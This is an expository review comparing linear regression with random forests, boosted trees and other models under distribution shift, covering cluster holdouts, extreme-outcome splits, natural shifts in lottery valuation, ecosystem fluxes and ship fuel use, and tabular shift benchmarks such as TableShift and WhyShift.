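Comparisons between hospitals mix several kinds of shift. For a cleaner test, researchers can remove a region from a single dataset, train models on the rest and test them on the removed part. If they choose the region using only the inputs, the result is covariate shift, and the models must extrapolate because the training data contain nothing from that region.

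### How leave-one-cluster-out validation works

Meredig and colleagues proposed leave-one-cluster-out validation in 2018 to build such tests for materials science. Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022) explain in *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* that chemists explore promising families of compounds more thoroughly than others, so a random split puts close relatives of many test compounds in the training set. A model can then score well even if it would fail on a new family.

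The procedure has three steps:

1. The researcher chooses a number of clusters, k, and the k-means algorithm places k centres at random.
2. The algorithm assigns each example to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats this until the centres stop moving.
3. The researcher trains a model on all the clusters but one, tests it on the remaining one, and does the same for each cluster in turn.

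A researcher could remove every cuprate superconductor from a dataset, train a model on the remaining materials, and check whether it predicts that cuprates superconduct.

A tree can predict a held-out cluster more easily when it lies between other clusters than when it lies at the edge of the data. Suppose y = 2x and the training inputs run from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10. A tree with very small leaves splits the gap at 5 and predicts 8 on one side and 12 on the other. Its error in the gap is therefore at most 2, but beyond x = 10 its error grows without limit as x increases.

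### One-feature lines against forests and neural networks

*Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) used this method to compare linear regressions with random forests and neural networks. Six of its nine datasets covered materials and molecules, with outcomes such as concrete strength and the melting points of compounds. The other three covered fish weight, aerofoil noise and the number of rings in abalone shells. The datasets had between 158 and 4,175 examples.

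The researchers split each dataset into training, validation and test parts ten times at random and ten times by cluster. For the cluster splits, they chose the number of clusters, k, at random between 3 and 10 and put each whole cluster into one of the three parts.

Each linear regression used a single feature. To find it, the researchers took powers and logarithms of the original features, multiplied between two and five of the results together, and repeated this 500,000 times per split. They kept the product that correlated most strongly with the outcome in the validation part, and then fitted a line to it in the training part. One such feature, for the strength of concrete, was

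√cement × age^(1/4) / (√fine aggregate × water^(3/2)).

The random forests and neural networks used all the original features, with scikit-learn's default settings.

To compare results across datasets, Muckley and colleagues divided each model's root mean squared error by the standard deviation of the outcomes in the test part. A perfect model would score 0, and one that always predicted the average outcome of the test part would score 1.

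| | Random splits | Held-out clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, one-feature line | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Median error, forests and networks | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Share of splits in which the line did better | 13% | about 40% |

On random splits, the linear models' error was twice that of the other models. On held-out clusters it was only about 5% higher, though the linear models still had the higher error more often than not. The linear models therefore had a much smaller shift gap, but they caught up mainly because the other models got much worse.

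Neither kind of model did well on the held-out clusters. R², another common measure, is the share of the variance in the outcome that a model explains, and it is negative when the model does worse than predicting the average. A normalised error of 0.81 corresponds to an R² of 0.34, and 0.77 to 0.41. On random splits, the forests and networks had a median R² of about 0.89.

The results varied considerably between datasets. The line almost always won on held-out clusters for fish weight and for the heat capacity of organic molecules, where the best engineered features had squared correlations with the outcome of 0.98 and 0.87. A fish's weight grows roughly with the product of its dimensions at any size, so a line fitted to that product can continue correctly to larger fish. A forest cannot predict a weight above that of the heaviest fish in its training data. For the electronic band gaps of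 perovskites, a group of minerals, the best engineered feature had a squared correlation of only 0.39.

### How far the design favoured the line

The linear regressions used an engineered feature chosen with validation outcomes that the forests and networks never used for training or tuning. In the cluster splits, the validation data came from a separate region, so the feature had already worked outside the training region. When Muckley and colleagues gave the forests and networks this feature as an extra input, performance on held-out clusters improved or stayed the same in most cases. Some of the linear regressions' success may therefore have come from the feature rather than from linearity.

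The other models may also have performed worse because they were run with default settings. Muckley and colleagues chose these deliberately, because tuning often improves predictions near the training data but may worsen extrapolation. A bigger limitation for judging trees is that the headline figures pool random forests with neural networks. The study also did not include gradient boosting.

The error measure divides root mean squared error by the standard deviation of the test outcomes. Similar examples often have similar outcomes, so this measure may exaggerate the losses on held-out clusters. A root mean squared error of 10 scores 0.33 if the test outcomes have a standard deviation of 30, but 0.67 if they have one of 15. This scales every model's error on a given split equally, so it doesn't change which model wins. Medians don't show how bad the worst predictions were, which matters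 for linear models because their errors can grow without limit.

Uneven cluster sizes are a more general problem with this kind of test. Durdy and colleagues note that clusters in materials data can differ in size by orders of magnitude. If one cluster contains 90% of the examples, holding it out leaves only 10% for training. A poor score may then reflect a shortage of training data rather than an inability to extrapolate.

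Muckley and colleagues required each part of a split to contain at least 10% of the dataset, so the training part could be as small as 10%, compared with 80% in the random splits. For the fish dataset, that would mean training on about 16 fish instead of 126. A one-feature line has only two coefficients to estimate, so a shortage of data harms it much less than it harms a forest or a neural network. Some of the line's relative improvement on held-out clusters may come from smaller training sets alone.

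Durdy and colleagues propose applying exp(−x²) to the features before clustering. In their tests, this made the clusters more even, and more of their random forests made usable predictions. They acknowledge that the function also distorts distances. It maps both 3 and 10 to nearly zero, so the new clusters may be less distinct in terms of the original features.

Even clusters of equal size can make an unrealistic test. In *Assessing data-driven predictions of band gap and electrical conductivity* (2024), one cluster contained about 95% of the oxides in the dataset, so holding it out left almost no oxides in the training data. The differences between a random forest and a neural network on these splits were not statistically significant. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites Sheridan's work on predicting the properties of future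 molecules, which found that splitting by date gave the most realistic estimates and that splits designed to make training and test molecules more dissimilar were too pessimistic. Most public datasets lack the dates needed to split this way.

### Later tests in materials and chemistry

Few later studies compare linear models directly with tree ensembles on held-out regions. Many compare trees with neural networks instead. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) held out all materials containing a given element and tested random forests, XGBoost and three neural models. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026) found that classical methods, notably tree ensembles, won more often overall than graph or sequence networks, though the networks became more competitive on some of the chemically harder splits.

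In *Extrapolative prediction of small-data molecular property using quantum mechanics-assisted machine learning*, Shimakawa, Kumada and Sato (2024) compared linear models, kernel methods and graph neural networks, but not forests or boosted trees. They tested the models on 12 properties of organic molecules, with datasets of 102 to 11,910 molecules. They held out extreme values of the property, clusters of molecules, or the molecules least similar to the rest. According to an announcement by the University of Tokyo, a linear regression performed best in the extrapolation tests. It used features from quantum chemistry and included interactions between them.

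Linear models can also fail badly on a new family of molecules. *Constructing and explaining machine learning models for chemistry* (2025) trained models on boron compounds with one molecular core and tested them on compounds with another. The models predicted fluoride ion affinity, a measure of how strongly a compound attracts electrons. Simple models, including linear regression, extrapolated poorly, while a neural network had a mean absolute error of 24.1 kJ/mol. The simple models failed partly because the ranges of some features differed considerably between the two families. The researchers improved the linear model by removing features based on how much each differed between the families and how well it correlated with fluoride ion affinity.

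Dalmau, Sigman and Alegre-Requena (2025), in *Machine learning workflows beyond linear models in low-data regimes*, tested whether careful tuning could make flexible models competitive on very small datasets. They compared linear regression with random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks on eight chemical datasets of 18 to 44 examples, using the same features for every model. Half of the tuning score came from ordinary cross-validation and half from an extrapolation test, in which they sorted the examples by outcome, held out the lowest and highest fifths in turn, and took the larger error.

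In ordinary cross-validation, the neural network matched or beat linear regression on four of the eight datasets. On separate test sets, a flexible model had the lowest error on five. The random forest was best in only one case, and Dalmau and colleagues suggest this may be because the tuning included extrapolation. But their final test sets were spread evenly over the range of outcomes, so these results mostly concern scarce data rather than held-out regions.

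### Holding out extreme outcomes

Scientists looking for new materials often want a model to predict record values, so many of these studies hold out the highest or lowest outcomes instead of a region of inputs. This causes conditional shift, because selecting on the outcome changes P(Y|X). For example, suppose houses of 120 m² sell for between 270 and 330 thousand, depending on their condition, which nobody recorded. If a researcher trains only on sales below 300 thousand, the average price of such houses in the training data falls from 300 to 285 thousand. P(Y|X) stays the same only if the inputs determine the outcome exactly.

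When the held-out region contains the highest outcomes, a random forest will underpredict them, because it cannot predict an outcome above the highest in its training data. In *Known Unknowns* (2025), random forests and two kinds of neural network rarely predicted values past the start of the held-out range. Boosted trees do not have this limit. *Extrapolative ML Models for Copolymers* (2024) found that XGBoost extrapolated better as the amount of training data grew, while random forests remained unreliable.

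Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026) tested models including both kinds of tree ensemble in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*. They trained the models on alloys in the 2018 release of the Materials Project, a public database of calculated properties, and used them to predict the formation energies of alloys added by 2021. The data were split by date, but the test energies also went beyond the training range, reaching 4.416 eV per atom compared with a training maximum of 1.575.

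Sugiura and Mizoguchi's method feeds features from neural networks trained on millions of other structures into a simple regression model. Here they used support vector regression, which they group with ridge regression as a simple method that extrapolates naturally. They took the results for the tree-based methods from an earlier study on the same data.

| Method | Root mean squared error (eV per atom) | R² |
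|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features, support vector regression | 0.296 | 0.87 |
| XGBoost | 0.537 | 0.58 |
| Linear forest (a hybrid of a linear model and a forest) | 0.606 | 0.47 |
| Standard features, support vector regression | 0.702 | 0.28 |
| Graph neural network trained end to end | 0.876 | −0.11 |
| Random forest | 0.879 | −0.12 |

With standard features, the simple method did clearly worse than XGBoost because of a few materials. For three of the methods, Sugiura and Mizoguchi report separate errors for materials above and below the highest training energy. These figures imply that only about 9% of the test materials were above it, but in the fourth row of the table, those materials account for about 89% of the squared error.

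XGBoost must also have done better on those materials. The simple method's error there was 2.26 eV per atom. XGBoost's can't have been above about 1.8, because its overall error would then have exceeded 0.537 even with perfect predictions everywhere else. Boosted trees therefore beat a method that was supposed to extrapolate better beyond the training range. This agrees with the engineering benchmark in which tree methods had lower average errors than neural networks under hard shift.

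Support vector regression is linear only with a linear kernel, so the result is not a clear defeat for linear models. The linear forest also did much better than the ordinary forest, which suggests that a linear trend helped. But the largest improvement in the table came from replacing the standard features with pretrained ones, which cut the error of support vector regression by more than half.

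The same researchers held out regions of a second dataset of 9,024 layered compounds, each with a host structure and another element inserted between its layers. When they tested on host structures absent from training, their method had an error of 0.099 eV per atom, compared with 0.120 for a neural network trained end to end. When they held out extreme energies, the error was 0.205 for their method and 0.378 for the neural network. These tests did not include tree ensembles.

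### Smooth curves against boosted trees

Dimitriadis and colleagues compared LightGBM with their additive model on regions held out from the interior of the data. The additive model is a sum of smooth curves for single features and pairs of features.

The researchers started with 48 datasets that had numerical features and outcomes. In each one, a search algorithm repeatedly adjusted a region inside the data to make its outcomes as hard as possible for a nearest-neighbour or support vector model to predict from the remaining examples. The researchers built usable regions for 40 datasets and kept the hardest third in each. They then set out to exclude datasets on which both models failed under shift, both did very well under shift, or neither did well without a shift. This left 22 datasets.

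For each dataset they compared the changes in the two models' R². On the "wind" dataset, for example, the additive model's R² fell from 0.81 to 0.57 and LightGBM's fell from 0.78 to 0.42, so the additive model's drop was about 0.12 smaller. The average difference over the 22 datasets was 0.247 in favour of the additive model, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.49 and a bootstrap p-value of 0.006. The additive model had the smaller loss on 18 of the datasets.

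Here the model with the smaller loss usually made better predictions. In the supplementary results, the additive model had the higher R² under shift on 16 of the 22 datasets.

| | Median R², no shift | Median R², held-out regions |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| LightGBM | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Two datasets, on laptop prices and US treasury data, supply 62% of the total advantage, and without them the average falls to 0.10. Under the study's own rules, the laptop dataset should have been excluded because both models had a negative R² there under shift. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. If each model were equally likely to have the smaller loss on any dataset, the additive model would do so on 18 or more of the 22 only about 0.2% of the time.

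The excluded datasets include the additive model's worst failures. On two versions of a dataset about computer activity, its R² under shift was −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was −5.7 and −5.5. Including them would turn the additive model's average advantage of 0.25 into a disadvantage of about 14. That average would not represent a typical dataset, but it shows how much worse the additive model's failures can be than LightGBM's. Dimitriadis and colleagues observed that the additive model's curves sometimes bend sharply where there are no data.

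The way the researchers chose the regions may also have worked against LightGBM. For 16 of the 22 datasets, they searched for regions that a nearest-neighbour model could not predict. Trees also rely on local averaging, so these regions were likely to be hard for them too. The researchers preferred the nearest-neighbour model because they expected it to bias the comparison least. The additive model's average advantage was 0.31 on those 16 datasets and 0.07 on the six where a support vector model guided the search. Six datasets are too few to establish that the choice of search model caused this difference, and the additive model still had the smaller loss on five of them.

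Additive models suit held-out interior regions because the remaining data can still cover each feature's full range. Suppose a researcher removes all the houses that are both medium-sized and of medium age. The training data still contain medium-sized houses of other ages and medium-aged houses of other sizes. A model that adds a curve for size to a curve for age can therefore learn both curves in full, and it will predict the missing houses well if the two features do not interact. With more features, the same applies to a model that also includes pairwise interactions, as long as every pair of values still occurs somewhere in the training data. This reasoning does not apply to houses larger than any in the data. *Beyond Limits* proposes a different data split, called leave-boundary-out, to find models that extrapolate well to the boundaries of the training distribution.

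The additive model is also far from linear, since its curves can bend in many places. It could have succeeded because it is smooth, because it has no interactions among three or more features, or both. Comparing a smooth model restricted to single features with boosted trees that have one split each would help separate these explanations, since such trees also add up contributions from single features, but in steps. However, Dimitriadis and colleagues tested only LightGBM and their own model on the held-out regions.

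## Which model wins when data come from a new place, period or group of people?

When a model moves to new people, new places or a later period, researchers don't choose where the gap in the data lies or how hard the test is, as they do when they hold out a region of a dataset. The relationship between inputs and outcome may also change. In three studies of regression under such natural shifts, different models did best. Economic formulas transferred better than a random forest when predicting how people value lotteries. Gradient boosting beat linear regression at predicting how ecosystems exchange water and carbon with the air. Linear regression beat both kinds of tree ensemble at predicting a ship's fuel use.

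### How people value lotteries

Economists who study attitudes to risk often ask people to compare a lottery with a sure payment. The certainty equivalent is the sure payment that a person considers exactly as good as the lottery, for example $3 for a 50% chance of winning $10. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a study, co-authored by Liang, that tested whether models fitted to one group's answers could predict another group's.

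The data came from 44 groups of people, called subject pools, with between 72 and 8,906 answers each. Every lottery had two possible prizes, z₁ and z₂, and paid z₁ with probability p, so the models had only three inputs.

The economists compared two flexible methods, a random forest and kernel ridge regression, with two economic models. Expected utility theory had one parameter to estimate. Cumulative prospect theory, which also allows people to misjudge probabilities, had four. When both prizes are gains, it gives a lottery the value

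w(p)z₁^α + (1 − w(p))z₂^α, where w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

and predicts the sure payment that has the same value. The parameter α sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal, while δ and γ set how people distort probabilities. A fourth parameter replaces α for losses.

Neither economic model is linear, and the study did not include linear regression. Its results are about models with a fixed formula and few parameters, of which linear models are only one kind.

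Within a single pool, the flexible methods did slightly better. Each had a lower error than both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools, but prospect theory's error was on average only 6% higher than the forest's.

The economists then trained each model on one pool and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of pools. Some pools are harder to predict than others, so they divided each error by the lowest error that any model achieved when fitted to the target pool. A score of 1 means that the model predicted as well as the best model fitted to the target pool, and a score of 2 means that its error was twice as large.

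| Model | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |

The forest and prospect theory both transferred almost perfectly in the easiest cases, but the forest did far worse in the hardest ones. In direct comparisons, the forest's error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's but rarely much lower.

These percentiles are relevant to the claim that simple models fail more predictably, and they can also be used to forecast the error on a new pool. If the pools resemble random draws from one population, that error will lie between the two percentiles with a probability of at least 2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1, or about 81%. The forest's interval is more than three times as wide as prospect theory's.

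### New lotteries or new people?

A new pool can differ from the training pool in its lotteries, which is covariate shift, or in how people value the same lotteries, which is conditional shift. Thirty of the pools help to separate the two because they had almost the same lotteries. They came from one study of risk preferences in 30 countries, which used the same 27 lotteries in 29 pools and 23 of those lotteries in the other. When the economists repeated the test on these pools alone, the methods had indistinguishable ranges of transfer error. The normalised scores still differed somewhat, but less than in the full data.

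Prospect theory's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from predicting new lotteries. If the forest had lost mainly because it was too flexible, as the simplicity argument suggests, it should also have done worse when only the people changed.

A simplified version of an example from the study shows why new lotteries matter so much. Suppose the training data contain only one answer, that a 50% chance of $10 is worth $3. Expected utility theory, with the utility of $z set to z^α, fits this answer when α is about 0.58. A decision tree fits it by predicting $3 for every lottery. If people in another pool value the same lottery at $4, both models are off by $1.

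Suppose the new lottery pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility theory predicts about $10.90. The tree still predicts $3, which is less than the smaller prize.

Three of the real pools were nearly as limited, because every lottery had the same pair of prizes and only the probabilities varied. A forest trained on such a pool cannot split on the prizes, so it makes the same prediction whether the larger prize is $10 or $1,000. When the training data came from one of these three pools, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times in all other transfers.

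The economists also predicted this ratio from the lotteries in the two pools, without using people's answers. Their predictions had about 70% less squared error than predicting the same ratio for every pair. If differences between people had caused most of the forest's disadvantage, the lotteries alone should not have predicted the ratio so well.

Kernel ridge regression also transferred poorly, so the weakness is not specific to trees. With the kernel used here, its predictions depend mainly on nearby training points and approach zero far from the data. Training on three pools instead of one reduced the disadvantage of both flexible methods, probably because three pools cover more kinds of lottery.

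The economists ran the flexible methods with default settings, after finding that tuning them by cross-validation within the training pool made transfer worse. Liang points to a similar result by Gechter and colleagues, in which structural economic models gave better recommendations than flexible methods for cash-transfer programmes in new places, but says more studies are needed to establish how general the pattern is. Wu (2026), whose dissertation *Computational Methods in Economics* includes the lottery study, likewise calls the evidence "suggestive".

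### Water and carbon at new sites

Instruments on towers measure how much water vapour and carbon dioxide an ecosystem exchanges with the air. There are too few towers to cover the globe, so researchers train models to estimate these exchanges, known as fluxes, everywhere else. In *FLUXtrapolation*, Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this task from hourly measurements at 207 sites between 2015 and 2022. The models take 13 inputs covering weather, vegetation and satellite observations.

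The benchmark covers three fluxes. Evapotranspiration is the water that plants, soil and wet surfaces release. Gross primary productivity is the carbon that plants take up through photosynthesis, and net ecosystem exchange is the ecosystem's overall gain or loss of carbon. For each flux, there are three tests:

- Later years: models train on data from 2015 to 2018 and predict 2019 to 2022 at the same sites.
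- New sites: models predict 40 randomly chosen sites that are absent from training.
- Warm sites: models predict the 40 sites with the highest average annual temperature after training on the cooler ones.

Fries and colleagues compared XGBoost with ordinary linear regression and several neural networks. They calculated a root mean squared error for each test site or, in the test on later years, for each year at each site. The table gives the 90th percentile of these hourly errors, which reflects performance in difficult cases. Evapotranspiration is in hundredths of a millimetre per hour, and the carbon fluxes are in micromoles of carbon dioxide per square metre per second.

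| Flux | Model | Later years | New sites | Warm sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evapotranspiration | XGBoost | 6.7 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Evapotranspiration | Linear regression | 8.1 | 8.6 | 10 |
| Gross primary productivity | XGBoost | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Gross primary productivity | Linear regression | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Net ecosystem exchange | XGBoost | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Net ecosystem exchange | Linear regression | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

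XGBoost's error was 12% to 22% lower in all nine comparisons. For evapotranspiration at the warm sites, it also had the lowest hourly error of all the methods, including the neural networks.

Many uses of these estimates depend on weekly or seasonal values rather than hourly ones. The next table gives the 90th-percentile error at the warm sites on coarser time scales, with XGBoost before the slash and linear regression after it.

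| Time scale | Evapotranspiration | Gross primary productivity | Net ecosystem exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly averages | 4.4 / 4.8 | 2.9 / 3.6 | 2.0 / 3.0 |
| Average seasonal cycle | 3.4 / 4.3 | 2.3 / 3.3 | 1.5 / 3.0 |
| Daily departures from that cycle | 2.5 / 2.8 | 1.4 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 1.3 |
| Differences between years | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.33 / 0.37 |
| Average level of each site | 3.1 / 3.8 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 1.2 / 2.5 |

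Fries and colleagues summarised all the tests and time scales with a skill score, the average proportion by which a method's error is below that of linear regression. Using the 90th percentile of error, XGBoost scored 0.16 for evapotranspiration, 0.17 for gross primary productivity and 0.24 for net ecosystem exchange. Using the median error, it scored 0.22, 0.26 and 0.31, so its advantage was larger in typical cases than in difficult ones.

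Their full results allow 108 comparisons between the two models, covering both ways of summarising the errors. Linear regression had the lower error in only six, all for differences between years. No method predicted these differences well, and a constant prediction often did nearly as well as the best model. The test on later years also had at most four years of test data per site.

Linear regression deteriorated less than XGBoost. Its median hourly error for evapotranspiration was 25% higher on warm sites than on later years (7.5 versus 6.0), while XGBoost's was 40% higher (5.6 versus 4.0). The pattern was the same for both carbon fluxes. The tests used different sites, so these increases don't measure the effect of the shift exactly.

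### Why the warm sites did not defeat the trees

In the test on warm sites, the models predict one hour at a time, and a summer afternoon at a cool site can be as hot as an ordinary afternoon at a warm one. So although the warm sites' annual averages were outside the range of the training data, many of their hourly inputs were probably within it. If so, the trees' flat predictions beyond that range would have reduced their accuracy very little.

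Linear regression also had a problem unrelated to the shift, because a weighted sum of temperature and light cannot represent how the two interact. Plants do not photosynthesise at night, however warm it is, so the effect of temperature on carbon uptake depends on the light. A tree can represent this interaction, which is much the same at every site, so a model that learns it at cool sites can use it at warm ones.

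Fries and colleagues found evidence in all three tests that the relationship between inputs and fluxes changed to some extent (conditional shift), which they attribute to unrecorded factors such as soil properties and the plants growing under the trees. They say these factors matter most for net ecosystem exchange. XGBoost's lead over linear regression was largest on this flux, whereas it should have been smallest if unrecorded factors generally favoured linear models.

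### A ship's fuel use in a later period

In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted the fuel use of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from its speed, its draft (how deep the hull sits in the water), the wind and the waves. They used 3.9 million records, taken once per second during steady cruising between August 2024 and June 2025.

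They first tested models with default settings on a random fifth of the records and, separately, on the most recent fifth. The table gives root mean squared errors in litres per hour.

| Model | Error, random fifth | R², random fifth | Error, last fifth | R², last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 77 | 0.80 | 65 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost | 23 | 0.98 | 169 | −0.10 |
| Random forest | 17 | 0.99 | 188 | −0.36 |

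The random test is a poor guide to how well a model will work in a new period. Almost every record in it has a near copy in the training data, taken a second earlier or later, so a forest can predict accurately from those neighbouring records. The large increase in the trees' errors therefore comes partly from removing these near copies, as well as from a change in the ship's operating conditions.

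Better settings helped the tree ensembles, but not enough. Chittamuru and colleagues tuned each model with three validation schemes:

- They divided the training period into five consecutive blocks and validated on each in turn.
- They used a growing window that always began at the start of the data, and validated on the last fifth of each window.
- They divided the period into three separate blocks, and within each one trained on the first 90% and validated on the rest.

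They also varied which measure of speed the models used. Speed over ground is known when planning a voyage, while speed through water is more closely related to hull resistance but depends on currents that a planner would have to forecast. The table gives the lowest and highest errors across the three validation schemes, measured on the last fifth of the records.

| Speed input | Ridge regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
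|---|---|---|---|
| Speed over ground | 65 | 90–161 | 114–128 |
| Speed through water | 62 | 72–80 | 105–133 |
| Both | 58 | 62–74 | 106–119 |

Ridge regression has one figure per row because all three validation schemes led to the same penalty. That penalty had almost no effect with so many records, so the model was practically ordinary linear regression. Ridge regression had a lower error than both tree ensembles in all nine combinations of speed input and validation scheme, and all 18 differences were statistically significant.

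XGBoost's errors are uncertain because the differences that Chittamuru and colleagues report with their significance tests don't match the errors in the table. For one of the models with both speeds, for example, the differences imply an error of about 80, while the table gives 62. Ridge regression has lower errors than XGBoost on either set of figures.

They also fitted a formula based on the physics of ships, with only three coefficients:

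fuel use = a × speed³ + c × draft + b.

With speed over ground as an input, its error was 86, slightly below the lowest error for a tuned tree ensemble with that input. As in the lottery study, a formula with few parameters transferred better than a forest.

### Why the forest stayed in a narrow band

Fuel use in the final period ranged from about 230 to 1,150 litres an hour. With both speeds as inputs, ridge regression's predictions ranged from below 200 to above 900. The forest's predictions stayed between about 450 and 850, and XGBoost rarely predicted less than 400.

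Chittamuru and colleagues attribute this partly to tree predictions being unable to leave the range of the training outcomes. That limit applies to forests but not strictly to boosted trees, and it is unlikely to explain the forest's narrow band of predictions either. Their error figures imply that fuel use had a standard deviation of about 174 litres an hour in the training data, compared with 161 in the final period. Outcomes within a band 400 litres an hour wide could hardly vary that much, so the training data very probably included values below and above the band.

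Their other explanation is more convincing. The ship's draft took several values during training but stayed at 5.995 metres throughout the final period, and both tree ensembles relied heavily on draft. If the ship had mostly used a lot of fuel at about this draft during training, a forest would have had few examples of low fuel use there to average. A linear model adds separate contributions from speed and draft, so it can learn the effect of speed at other drafts and apply it here. The shift would then consist of new combinations of familiar values, as with the patients who take two drugs together.

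The ranking might also have been different in another period. With both speeds as inputs, XGBoost had a lower average validation error than ridge regression under all three schemes:

| Validation scheme | Ridge regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five blocks in turn | 86 | 72 | 125 |
| Growing window | 91 | 86 | 96 |
| Three separate blocks | 86 | 59 | 81 |

An analyst who chose between the two by validation error would have picked XGBoost, which did worse in the final period. The significance tests do not show whether that ranking would hold in other periods, because they compare 100 consecutive segments of that one period. Chittamuru and colleagues think the trees probably did poorly because the data covered a limited range of conditions, from one ship over less than a year. They think data from more ships and seasons could narrow or reverse the gap.

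### Why the winners differ

One reason is how well a simple formula describes the relationship. Prospect theory uses the same formula for lotteries of any size, so it can predict choices involving prizes that are missing from a training pool. The ship's fuel use should rise with roughly the cube of its speed, but the ship usually cruised at around 12 knots, and a cubic curve is close to a straight line over a limited range. Between 9 and 15 knots, the fitted physics formula rises by about 580 litres an hour, and the best straight line stays within about 50 litres an hour of it. The ecosystem fluxes depend on interactions between light, temperature and vegetation, which linear regression on the original inputs misses at every site.

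The studies also differ in how varied their training data are. In the flux study, the data came from well over a hundred sites with different climates, so a new site had a good chance of resembling some of them. In the main lottery test, the data came from a single pool. The ship study had about three million training records, but they came from one vessel and most were nearly identical to their neighbours. For a local method, the number of records matters less than whether some of them are close to the new inputs.

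Unrecorded factors had no consistent effect on the ranking. Ship models given only speed over ground had no direct information about currents. Replacing speed over ground with speed through water reduced ridge regression's error by 5% and XGBoost's by 20% to 50%, so the missing information appears to have increased XGBoost's error more. The same change reduced the forest's error under one validation scheme and increased it under the other two. In the flux study, XGBoost had its largest lead on the flux most affected by unrecorded factors. In the lottery study, differences between people affected all the models about equally.

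## What do the standard benchmarks of shifted tabular data show?

A benchmark runs the same models on many datasets, so its results depend less on the peculiarities of any one dataset. Researchers have built several benchmarks of tabular data (data in rows and columns) in which the test data differ from the training data. These benchmarks are of limited use for comparing linear models with tree ensembles, because some include no linear model and most of their tasks are classification.

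*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The test data come from different schools, regions, insurance types or other groups than the training data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces WhyShift, a benchmark built from census and traffic records. Its experiments cover more than 86,000 model configurations, mostly trained on data from one state, city or year and tested on another.

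*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2025) collected eight industrial datasets and tested models on the most recent records. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) used three regression datasets on ships' power use and air temperature, with new wind speeds, climates and periods in the test data. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced the largest of these benchmarks, BeyondArena, which has 142 datasets. Some are split at random, some by time, and some by group, so that, for example, a hospital in the test data never appears in training.

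| Benchmark | Outcomes | Linear model | Tree ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | Yes or no | None | XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost |
| WhyShift | Yes or no | Logistic regression | Random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM |
| TabReD | Three yes-or-no, five numerical | Yes | Random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost |
| Wild-Tab (main experiments) | Numerical | None | None |
| BeyondArena | Classes and numbers | Yes | Five kinds |

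TableShift cannot show whether linear models cope better with shift than trees do, because none of its 19 methods is linear. It compares boosted trees with neural networks, some of them trained with methods meant to make them robust. No method consistently beat the boosted trees. The robust training methods reduced the shift gap by lowering performance on the source, without improving it on the target.

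TableShift is also a poor guide to how much accuracy trees usually lose under shift, because Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks where well-tuned standard models had a statistically significant shift gap. The gaps for the best boosted trees ranged from about 1 to 34 percentage points of accuracy.

The same three researchers had reported in 2022 that tree ensembles were robust across demographic subgroups, but such tests may involve only mild shifts. Liu and colleagues took five datasets often used in these tests, trained XGBoost on the largest group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. Its error was only slightly higher than that of a model trained on the smallest group, so the relationship between inputs and outcome was probably much the same in both groups.

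### Why accuracy fell in WhyShift

To find out why a model became less accurate, Liu and colleagues compared its error in the source and the target on a range of inputs common to both. They attributed any difference there to conditional shift and the rest of the drop in accuracy to the change in inputs. Any drop caused by extrapolation would be attributed to the change in inputs, because the inputs responsible have no counterparts in the source.

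The paper examines 169 source-target pairs. In most of the pairs where XGBoost's accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, conditional shift caused most of the loss. The paper gives the proportion of these pairs as 80% in one place and 87% in another.

Missing features are a likely cause. When XGBoost predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, its accuracy fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Adding a feature for how well people spoke English raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7% but made no significant difference in South Dakota.

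Gardner and colleagues tentatively suggest that covariate shift matters more than conditional shift in their tasks. Their evidence is that changes in the models' predictions were almost perfectly correlated with changes in the inputs. However, a trained model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so conditional shift alone can't change them. The correlation therefore doesn't show why accuracy fell.

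### Logistic regression against trees

The next table gives percentage accuracy on the target for the seven pairs that Liu and colleagues chose to represent different kinds of shift. The second column gives the share of XGBoost's loss that they attributed to conditional shift.

| Task | Conditional shift | Logistic regression | Random forest | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 100% | 73.7 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 73.0 |
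| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 89% | 73.2 | 72.9 | 71.4 | 71.7 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 82% | 76.9 | 72.0 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 62% | 66.3 | 68.3 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| Severe traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 60% | 67.7 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
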